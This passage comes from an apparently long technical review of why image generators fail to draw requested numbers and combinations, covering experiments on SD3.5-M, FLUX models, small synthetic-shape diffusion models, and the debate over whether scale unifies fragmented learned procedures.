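Training on correct captions hardly helped with numbers above twelve. People who counted the objects found that the model trained on correct captions usually drew twelve when asked for any number from twelve to twenty-five. Above ten, its counts followed the order of the requested numbers no better than those of the model trained on shuffled captions. The shuffled-caption model drew 33 to 36 objects when asked for twelve to twenty-five, so SD3.5-M can draw more than twenty-five objects in an image.

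The gains at six and eight deserve more attention than the study gives them. The training pictures included neither of those counts and none of the test objects. What the model learned still carried over to the new counts and objects, which would be surprising if it needed a separate counting procedure for every object. Because the training changed the weights, this is evidence about what SD3.5-M can easily learn, and only indirectly about the abilities it had before.

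The diffusion classifier's results for large numbers are less discouraging. Yue and Vance applied it to pictures that SD3.5-M had generated correctly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 to 0.99 at telling two objects from four, and 0.68 to 0.83 at telling twelve from twenty-five. The model therefore associates "twenty-five" with some feature of pictures of twenty-five things. That feature might be the size of the objects, since more of them had to fit into the same frame.

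### Putting a grid in the noise

SD3.5-M can be much more accurate when it doesn't have to get the number from words. The researchers cut one object out of a picture the model had drawn, pasted copies of it into a grid with the requested number, and mixed the grid with the starting noise:

start = 0.091 × encoded grid + 0.909 × noise

The model then ran the last 31 of its 40 steps with the ordinary prompt. When people counted the objects, 59% of the pictures had exactly the right number, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The same method raised FLUX.2 [klein]'s accuracy from 13% to 93%, although its pictures kept much of the pasted look.

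The grid helps even if it doesn't show the right object. On a slightly different set of requests, SD3.5-M drew the right number of objects, as counted by the detector, in 52% of pictures when the grid held copies of the requested object, 35% when it held copies of a different object, and 24% when it held plain ellipses in the right colour. Describing the same rows and columns in the prompt produced the right number in only 7% of pictures.

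An earlier method works on a similar principle. According to Yue and Vance, *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced count-aware starting noise, with a layout for the requested number of objects built in. This raised the rate of exact counts from 20% to 85% on a synthetic set with up to fifty objects.

A grid of twenty cribs already contains the number twenty, just as an optimised steering vector can contain the concept it is supposed to reveal. A correct picture made from the grid therefore doesn't show that the model could count all along and only needed a better input. To find out where the number came from, the researchers planted one number and asked for another in the prompt. SD3.5-M, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev drew the number in the prompt in at most 3.5% of pictures. They kept the planted number in 50% to 64%, after subtracting the rate expected by chance.

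The prompt can change which objects are in the grid, but not how many. When the prompt named a new object of similar shape, SD3.5-M turned most of the planted objects into the new one in 75% of pictures. The success of the planted grid shows that SD3.5-M can preserve a large number of objects and draw them properly, but it is not evidence that the model can produce that number itself.

### Numeral features in FLUX.1

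*DifFRACT*, which traced the colour red through FLUX.1 [schnell], also studied small numbers in a similar way. One feature in the image stream responds to several objects at once. It was five times as active for five apples as for one, but about equally active for three and five. In the text stream, "three apples" mainly activated a feature for "three", with some activity for "two" and "several". "Five apples" activated a diffuse mixture of features for every number from two to eight, as well as "several".

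The researchers then amplified the features for one number at a time while the prompt asked for five objects. They used 16 prompts with five seeds each, and one person counted the results without knowing which features had changed:

| Amplified number | Average count |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

They conclude that the model represents the order of the numbers but has no sharp representation of their values. The averages don't really establish the second part, because each is between 1.05 and 1.49 above the amplified number. The features therefore behave like a fairly accurate scale that consistently reads about one object too high. The diffuse activity for "five apples" is better evidence of a blurred number. A blur could also explain why generators so often draw one or two objects too many or too few.

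These features come much closer to controlling quantity than the direction taken from "two" and "four" in SD3.5-M. But the two studies used different models and ranges of numbers. The averages also combine all 16 prompts, so they can't show whether the features work equally well for every object.

### Which explanation fits?

The best-supported explanation for SD3.5-M's failures above ten is that it lacks a capability, narrowly defined. The model can draw a crowd of 35, and its text encoders put large numbers in the right order, but it seems to lack a procedure that turns a large number into a matching crowd. The evidence is an incomplete list of failed attempts. For example, the researchers didn't optimise a steering vector on crowds of one object and try it on another. The 59% from planted grids doesn't count against this explanation, because the grid supplied the number.

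It is less likely that the model can count but the prompt fails to trigger that ability, because the number reaches the denoiser in time and has some effect there. Rewording the prompt, amplifying the number and sending different numbers through the two kinds of text encoder all failed to make that effect move the count in the requested direction. Some other signal might still work.

Interference seems unlikely to explain why the order is not above 0.5, even though the type of object explains two thirds of the variation in the counts. That variation may mean the model has a usual number for each object, which overrides the number in the prompt. But the order compares pictures of the same object from the same noise, so a fixed preference for eight cribs affects both pictures equally. If the word "twenty-five" had even a weak effect against that preference, the order should still be above 0.5.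 An association strong enough to cancel that effect completely could explain the result, but then amplifying the number should have restored at least some of the direction.

Some evidence suggests that image generators use separate procedures to count different objects. The counts of some objects repeatedly move in different directions, and SDXL does better on the selected list. This evidence is weak for SD3.5-M. If the model had a separate procedure that worked for desks, the number of desks it draws should follow the request, but nobody has identified a type of object for which it reliably does this past ten. Grok 3's results with people and plants might be more promising to study, but outsiders can't examine its activations.

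All five models clearly have some ability to follow a requested number below ten. Their errors in that range, and those of FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image up to twenty-five, don't fit neatly into any of the four explanations, because these treat a concept as either present in the picture or absent. A counting procedure can be shared, reachable and free of interference, and still be imprecise.

### The missing cross-object test

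No published experiment seems to have checked whether the components that set the number of one object also set the number of another. The probe in *Same Layout, Different Count* was tested on new number words rather than new objects. The LoRA was tested on new objects, but only after training had changed the model.

The swap suggested for the colours of doors and cars would work here too. A tester could find the components that matter most for the difference between "two apples" and "six apples", then swap them between "two chairs" and "six chairs". It makes sense to start with objects whose counts reliably follow the request, and with small numbers, since SD3.5-M has no known procedure for large ones. The tester could then try larger numbers with FLUX.2 [klein], or with SDXL and the objects for which it best follows the requested count. For numbers above ten, the tester should score the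 direction of the change as well as the exact count, because otherwise a shared but imprecise procedure would look like a failure.

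## Whether coverage and scale merge separate procedures

If a generator has separate procedures for the same concept, an obvious remedy is more training, with more varied pictures or a larger network. Researchers disagree about whether that would lead the network to a single procedure that works everywhere or just add more procedures until the gaps between them are too small to notice.

The clearest evidence comes from models that researchers train from scratch on pictures they rendered themselves, because that is the only way to be certain that a combination is new. But these pictures usually show simple shapes. As a compromise, Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, also tried a model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs. It could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, which no training picture showed.

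### Six skills with known limits

Sethi and colleagues' setup, the Visual Generative Lab, covers six skills: size, position, rotation, count, colour and shape. The pictures are 64 pixels wide and show plain objects, such as circles or an arrow. The model receives the requested values as numbers or category labels rather than words, and simple rules score the results. For size, a program measures the circle's area, and the circle must overlap the correct one by at least 90%.

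The researchers tested values between the ones in the training set (interpolation) and values outside its range (extrapolation). The figures are averages over three training runs, or ten for rotation:

| Skill | Training range | Training values | Between them | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | a square 36 pixels wide | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
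| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 100% | – | 52.5% |

The three runs averaged for count differed widely. One failed on every out-of-range number except zero, for which it correctly drew nothing. Size was more predictable, and all three runs usually succeeded up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27. When the researchers changed the training range, these limits moved with it. A model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels worked from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 worked from 7 to at least 32.

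Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures of the same kind, with about the same number of training steps, made no clear difference to any skill. A network with 14 times as many weights did better on average with out-of-range counts (72.1%) and positions (42.5%), but worse with sizes (44.5%) and angles (62.0%). None of these differences was larger than the spread between runs of the smaller network.

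A model that fails outside its training range may still have a single procedure for size that becomes inaccurate for circles larger than any in the training set. The result of a side experiment looks more like fragmentation into separate procedures. When the researchers replaced the number for the size with CLIP's embedding of a sentence stating the size, the model still drew all 16 training sizes correctly, but its accuracy on sizes between them fell from 96.8% to 13.3%. It had apparently learned 16 separate sizes instead of a scale. This was a single run, but it suggests that the form of the request can affect whether a network learns a general procedure.

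### Ten runs with the same training score

Rotation is the most revealing skill, because the researchers trained that model ten times on the same pictures with the same settings. Only the random seed for training differed. Every run drew an arrow at any angle between 45° and 315° almost perfectly. Outside that range, the runs fell into three groups:

| Runs | Average error on training angles | Average error outside | Accuracy outside |
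|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.24° to 0.32° | 0.5° to 1.9° | 99.9% to 100% |
| Three | 0.30° to 0.37° | 8° to 15° | 32% to 63% |
| Three | 0.28° to 0.33° | 43° to 59° | 37% to 53% |

The last three runs collapsed near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. One of them drew X-shaped blobs there instead of arrows.

Across the ten runs, error on the training angles correlates only weakly (0.14) with error outside the range, so nobody could have picked out the good runs from their training results. The run with the largest error outside the range had the third-smallest error on the training angles. Training accuracy therefore doesn't identify the procedure a network has learned, just as you can't tell from a perfectly drawn skull whether a network draws both halves in the same way.

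The runs that collapsed didn't necessarily have more procedures than the others. Sethi and colleagues compared the runs' pictures but not their internal mechanisms, so we don't know what the four successful runs had in common. Small experiments can also miss the collapse. If 30% of runs collapse, someone who trains three models has a 34% chance of seeing none collapse.

### How many colours a shape needs

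The lab's experiments on combinations bear more directly on fragmentation. Sethi and colleagues trained models on some combinations of colour and shape and tested them on the missing ones, using about 15,000 training pictures each time. A picture counted as correct only if both features were right. These are some of the results:

| Shapes | Colours | Combinations in training | Average colours per shape | Missing combinations correct |
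|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 of 32 | 2 | 38% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 of 64 | 4 | 59% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 of 32 | 4 | 90% |
| 8 | 8 | 32 of 64 | 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 16 | 32 of 128 | 4 | 100% (one run) |
| 4 | 8 | 24 of 32 | 6 | 100% |

Going from 8 combinations to 24 in the smallest grid raised accuracy from 38% to 100%, even though each combination then had only a third as many pictures. Coverage isn't the whole explanation, because the model in the fifth row saw only a quarter of its grid and still drew the missing combinations perfectly. The average number of colours per shape predicts accuracy somewhat better than coverage does, and all the models with six or more colours per shape got everything right. But the total number of combinations predicts accuracy about equally well, and with only twelve settings the researchers couldn't separate the two.

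Other pairs of skills mostly showed the same improvement. As nominal coverage rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy on missing combinations rose from 38% to 97% for count paired with colour, and from 46% to nearly 100% for size paired with position. These models also received more pictures and more training steps as coverage rose, so the experiment with a fixed number of pictures is better evidence. The exception was shape paired with count, where accuracy at 75% coverage was only 10% for shape and 46% for count. In most of those pictures the objects touched and merged, so the spacing may be the cause.

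It also matters which combinations are in the training set. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained models on pictures of two icons, one above the other, and asked for pairs that the training set didn't contain. They measured two properties of each training set. The first is completeness:

completeness of a position = icons that appear there in training ÷ all icons

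The second is balance, which is 1 if every icon appears equally often at the top and the bottom. An icon that appears at the top nine times out of ten scores 0.47.

A training set can contain many pairs and still never show a particular icon at the bottom. Models trained on such incomplete sets never reached full accuracy on new pairs, while complete and balanced sets led to perfect accuracy even with low coverage. Coverage alone predicted accuracy poorly, and one training set led to better results than four others with much higher coverage.

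With photographs of 15 household objects, the differences were similar but the models were much worse. These training sets all contained a little under half of the possible combinations:

| Completeness, left and right | Balance | New combinations correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 0.63 | 19% |
| 100% and 100% | 0.73 | 10% |
| 100% and 100% | 0.88 | 29% |
| 100% and 100% | 1.00 | 49% |

The second row doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because its training set was more complete and balanced than the first row's but led to worse results. The most common mistake in these experiments was drawing the right objects in the wrong order.

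Sethi and colleagues trained a model on each of five random selections of 16 combinations from the smallest colour-and-shape grid. Four of the models got every missing combination right, and the fifth got 87.5% of them right. Chang and colleagues may have found something different because they deliberately skewed their selections, whereas a random selection is usually fairly balanced. Internet photographs are probably closer to the skewed sets, since they show people riding horses far more often than horses riding people.

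### One request that spoils another

If a network handles its skills independently, requesting an out-of-range value for one should leave the others intact. Sethi and colleagues tested this in a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour. Requesting an out-of-range size left accuracy on the other three at 100%. But requesting an out-of-range position reduced accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% and on size from 100% to 79.5%, while colour stayed at 100%. In a model that controlled only position and size, requesting an out-of-range position reduced accuracy on size from 99.7% to 8.9%.

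This resembles the "entangled" part of FER, but colour may have stayed correct only because it is easier to score. In the model with four skills, 65% of the pictures with an out-of-range position contained a malformed object that matched no shape, and a malformed red object still counts as red.

The researchers also gave eight pretrained generators similar tasks as text prompts, asking for red circles in a stated number, position or size, or for arrows pointing in one of eight directions. FLUX.2 klein was the best at three of the tasks, getting 58% of the counts, 89% of the positions and 74% of the directions right. PixArt-Σ, an older model, got 32.5% of the counts, 14% of the directions and 11% of the positions, the same as guessing among the nine possible positions.

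No generator followed the requested size better than chance. The generators can presumably draw both large and small circles, so the capability seems more likely to be unreachable than absent. Few captions say what percentage of the picture's width an object takes up. The newer models score better, but that doesn't show that scale merges procedures, because the models differ in their data and text encoders as well as in size.

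### Why a new combination can appear suddenly

A model may suddenly begin to draw a combination that it has failed on for most of its training. There is a more ordinary explanation for this than separate procedures merging.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. Of the eight possible combinations, the training set contained large red circles and the three kinds that differ from them in one feature. The models learned these first, then the combinations that differ in one feature from the nearest training examples, such as large blue triangles. Small blue triangles, which differ in two, appeared last and suddenly, after about 40 passes through the training data.

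A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if all three features are right, so the success rates multiply. Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a simple formula. Suppose a model needs n skills and has the same chance p of learning each one at every step. The chance that it has learned all of them after t steps is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^t]^n

If p is 0.05, each skill has a 51% chance of being in place after 14 steps, but all three together have only a 13% chance. After 45 steps, the chances are 90% and 73%. The three together need 66 steps to reach 90%. The combination therefore lags and then catches up quickly, even though no individual skill has changed suddenly. In the actual experiment, colour was the slowest skill and held back the rest. The formula also assumes that the model learns each skill independently and never forgets one, which may not hold for real networks.

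Multiplication is also a useful baseline for finished models. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of how image generators handle negation, counting and spatial relations, define a ratio for prompts that combine several requirements:

ρ = joint success rate ÷ product of the separate success rates

In the survey's hypothetical example, a model that succeeds 70% of the time on each of three requirements should satisfy all three 34% of the time. If it does so only 20% of the time, the ratio ρ is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that the requirements interfere with each other. Fragmentation could cause this, but so could a picture too crowded to fit the fourth apple.

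Okawa and colleagues also found that adding missing pictures later may not repair a model. In one training set, one value of a feature appeared only on triangles, and the model drew triangles when asked for circles with that value. The researchers then added one of the missing combinations and continued training. In one case the old mistake remained, and in two others the new combination overwrote what the model had learned before. Training a finished model on red spheres might therefore give a worse result than including them from the start.

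### The same pictures with different labels

Bradley's experiments show that coverage isn't the only thing that determines how a network composes. She trained models on rendered scenes with one to three objects, then asked for more objects at specified places. The first three models had the same architecture and the same training pictures, and differed only in how the labels described the objects' positions. The last two had the labels of earlier models but a modified architecture. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could place:

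| Position labels | Trained on 1 to 3 objects | Trained on 1 to 5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid that marks every object | 7 | 10 |
| Grid that marks one object | 2 | 3 |
| List of every position | 3 | 6 |
| Grid that marks one object, local network | 9 | 10 |
| List of every position, local network | 9 | not tested |

The threshold is lenient because it requires the model to succeed only sometimes at each number up to the limit. Even so, the difference between seven objects and three is large for models trained on the same pictures.

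A "local" network predicts the noise at each point using only the nearby part of the picture and the requests that concern it. Bradley proved that these local predictions are equivalent to a particular structure in the pictures themselves:

p(picture | all requests) = p × p(region 1 | request 1) × p(region 2 | request 2) × …

In such a picture, each request controls its own region and doesn't affect the others. The model that reached seven objects had learned on its own to make mostly local predictions, while the two that failed had not. When Bradley built locality into the network, both kinds of labels worked, so locality is a likely cause of the success rather than just a side effect.

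In FER's terms, locality makes a network factored but not necessarily unified. A network could draw each object without affecting the others and still use a different procedure for each corner of the canvas. That is unlikely in these models because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, but nothing similar guarantees a single procedure for a concept like an extra thumb.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large generators. In SDXL, the words of a prompt influenced different parts of the picture almost equally, and the model rarely put a horse, a dog and a cat in the requested places. Bradley then looked at SDXL's internal activations and found some separation between animals and art styles, but not much. Full separation would make the average similarity between directions from different categories zero. It was between 0.27 and 0.33, compared with 0.41 to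 0.47 within a category.

### The dispute over scale

Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimists" for people who expect good internal representations to develop by themselves as data and computing power grow. They admit that people rarely state this view outright, so it is partly their reconstruction. The intuitive argument for it is that large models keep performing better, and it is hard to see how they could if their representations weren't improving too.

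Kumar and colleagues reply that wider coverage can hide fragmentation without removing it. A network with a separate procedure for each common context will do well where training data are plentiful but will still have gaps where they are scarce. Data are always scarce for really new scientific or artistic ideas, so more data would help least with these ideas, for which a general procedure would be most valuable.

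Kumar and colleagues also think the order of learning matters. Children learn arithmetic before calculus, but a language model is trained on both at once. Since its arithmetic isn't yet good enough to build on, it may develop one set of shortcuts for sums and another for calculus. Merging them later could take a lot of data or computing power, if it is possible at all. Kumar and colleagues don't expect a carefully arranged curriculum to solve this completely, because there would be billions of arbitrary choices to make, such as whether to teach toasters before ovens.

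Their main evidence that order matters is that the bred skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like skulls. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave the same evolutionary algorithm a finished Picbreeder image as its target. The resulting networks were larger than the ones people had bred without a target. This suggests that the route to the picture matters more than the algorithm, although a large network isn't necessarily fragmented. A more direct test would be to train identical networks on the same pictures in different orders.

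Kumar and colleagues also have some evidence from larger networks. Researchers found many narrow rules in a network trained on the board game Othello, such as one that applies only if the last move was A4 and two particular squares are occupied. Others found that the language model Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that about 40 plus about 50 is about 92. The Othello rules look fragmented, but the estimate doesn't, because a model could use the same rough method for every sum.

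The best reason for optimism may be grokking, in which a network fits its training data, keeps failing on new cases for a long time, and then begins to get them right. One account includes a late "cleanup" stage, in which the network discards its memorised solutions in favour of a general one. Kumar and colleagues accept that something similar might merge separate procedures, but they point out that grokking depends on dataset size and on the exact strength of weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, so it may not happen often.

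Some image generators generalise late. In some of Chang and colleagues' runs, accuracy on new pairs reached 100% well after accuracy on the training pairs did. Okawa and colleagues also compare their late improvements to grokking. But Okawa and colleagues' formula shows that a late jump can happen without any merging, and neither team looked inside the networks for discarded procedures.

The failures are not conclusive either. Chang and colleagues ended a run once its test results had gone 100 passes through the data without improving, so a few of their failed models might have improved later. Sethi and colleagues trained without weight decay, which may have made a late cleanup less likely.

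In their survey, Vatsa and colleagues reject the optimistic view for different reasons. They blame the training data, the attention mechanism and the way researchers measure success. Explicit negations such as "no" or "without" appear in only about 0.4% of captions in MS COCO, a widely used collection, and about 0.6% in the much larger LAION-400M. Scenes with more than five objects make up less than 2% of the data. They also argue that attention works with continuous quantities and has no counting step, and that common metrics give high scores to plausible-looking pictures even when they are wrong.

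The argument about data is convincing, especially after Chang and colleagues' results. The argument about attention is too strong, because Sethi and colleagues' default model uses attention throughout and still learned to draw two to seven objects perfectly. In two of three runs, it could handle some numbers outside that range. The survey's claim that scaling won't help rests mainly on reports from 2023 and 2024 about DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. Newer models still fail on the survey's example prompts, but these are very demanding. One is for a car park with eight rows, three of them partly empty, two entrances on perpendicular sides and three light poles that aren't in a line.

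The two sceptical positions lead to different predictions. If Vatsa and colleagues are right, larger models of the same kind should still fail visibly when a prompt combines several requirements. Kumar and colleagues expect many visible failures to disappear while the fragmentation remains. A new generator that met every requirement in the car park prompt would be evidence against Vatsa and colleagues' survey but not against Kumar and colleagues' FER hypothesis.

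### GPT-3's chickens and GPT-4's silence on the matter

GPT-3 had trouble adding up chickens, and GPT-4 no longer does. Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may just have better coverage of the same fragmented knowledge. Alternatively, it "seems to have experienced holistic unification", their term for separate procedures becoming one, presumably because it saw many more examples of simple arithmetic. Either explanation would account for the improvement, so better behaviour can't settle the dispute.

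Both interpretations predict the same correct answers, and there are other possible explanations. GPT-3 might have had a single addition procedure that something about the animal prompt disturbed, in which case there was nothing to merge. The original difference might also have been luck, since each prompt was tried only three times.

"Merging" is also slightly misleading here, because GPT-4 is a separate network, not a later stage of GPT-3's training. Comparing the two can show at most that one kind of training leads to a general procedure and another doesn't. Only measurements of one network at different stages of training could show that it had separate procedures and later combined them.

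A harder behavioural test, such as asking for the total of 3 blickets, 2 daxes and 4 wugs, would help a little, since a model can't have learned a special way to add things that don't exist. Success would show that the model doesn't need a separate procedure for every noun. But it might still have one procedure for familiar animals and another for everything else.

### Observations that would decide it

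The experiment has to combine known training data with a look inside the network. A developer could train a series of models on a growing share of a colour-and-shape grid, always leaving out the same few combinations. The two views predict different results as coverage grows:

| Test | Coverage leads to a shared procedure | Coverage hides separate ones |
|---|---|---|
| Draw combinations from the training set | succeeds | succeeds |
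| Draw the missing combinations | increasingly succeeds | mostly fails |
| Disable the components for red cubes, then draw red cylinders | increasingly fails | succeeds |
| Teach the model a new colour on cubes only, then ask for other shapes in it | increasingly succeeds | fails |

The first row is the only one an ordinary benchmark is sure to measure. Sethi and colleagues' results for the second row favour a shared procedure, because it is hard to explain how a model could draw every missing combination if it used a separate procedure to make each shape red. The network might still have two or three procedures for red that each cover several shapes. Disabling components would test that.

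The fourth row tests Kumar and colleagues' claim about learning, that a fragmented network can't apply an improvement in one context to another. The results so far are mixed. When Okawa and colleagues added a missing combination to a finished model, the others remained wrong. When SD3.5-M received extra training in counting, the improvement carried over to new objects. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, though, and interference could explain the failure in the first one.

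To test the effect of order, the developer could teach one group of models colour on a single shape before introducing the others, and train a second group on the same pictures in mixed order. If order matters as much as Kumar and colleagues suspect, disabling the components for red cubes should impair the drawing of red cylinders more in the first group. To test for late merging, the developer would save copies of each model throughout training and repeat the test on each. Grokking would be a good explanation if the effect on cylinders grew long after the model had mastered its training pictures.

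These experiments needn't take much compute, since Sethi and colleagues trained most of their small models on a single graphics card. But the developer would have to train each kind of model many times. If collapse is as common as it was for rotation, there is a 3% chance that none of ten runs would show it.
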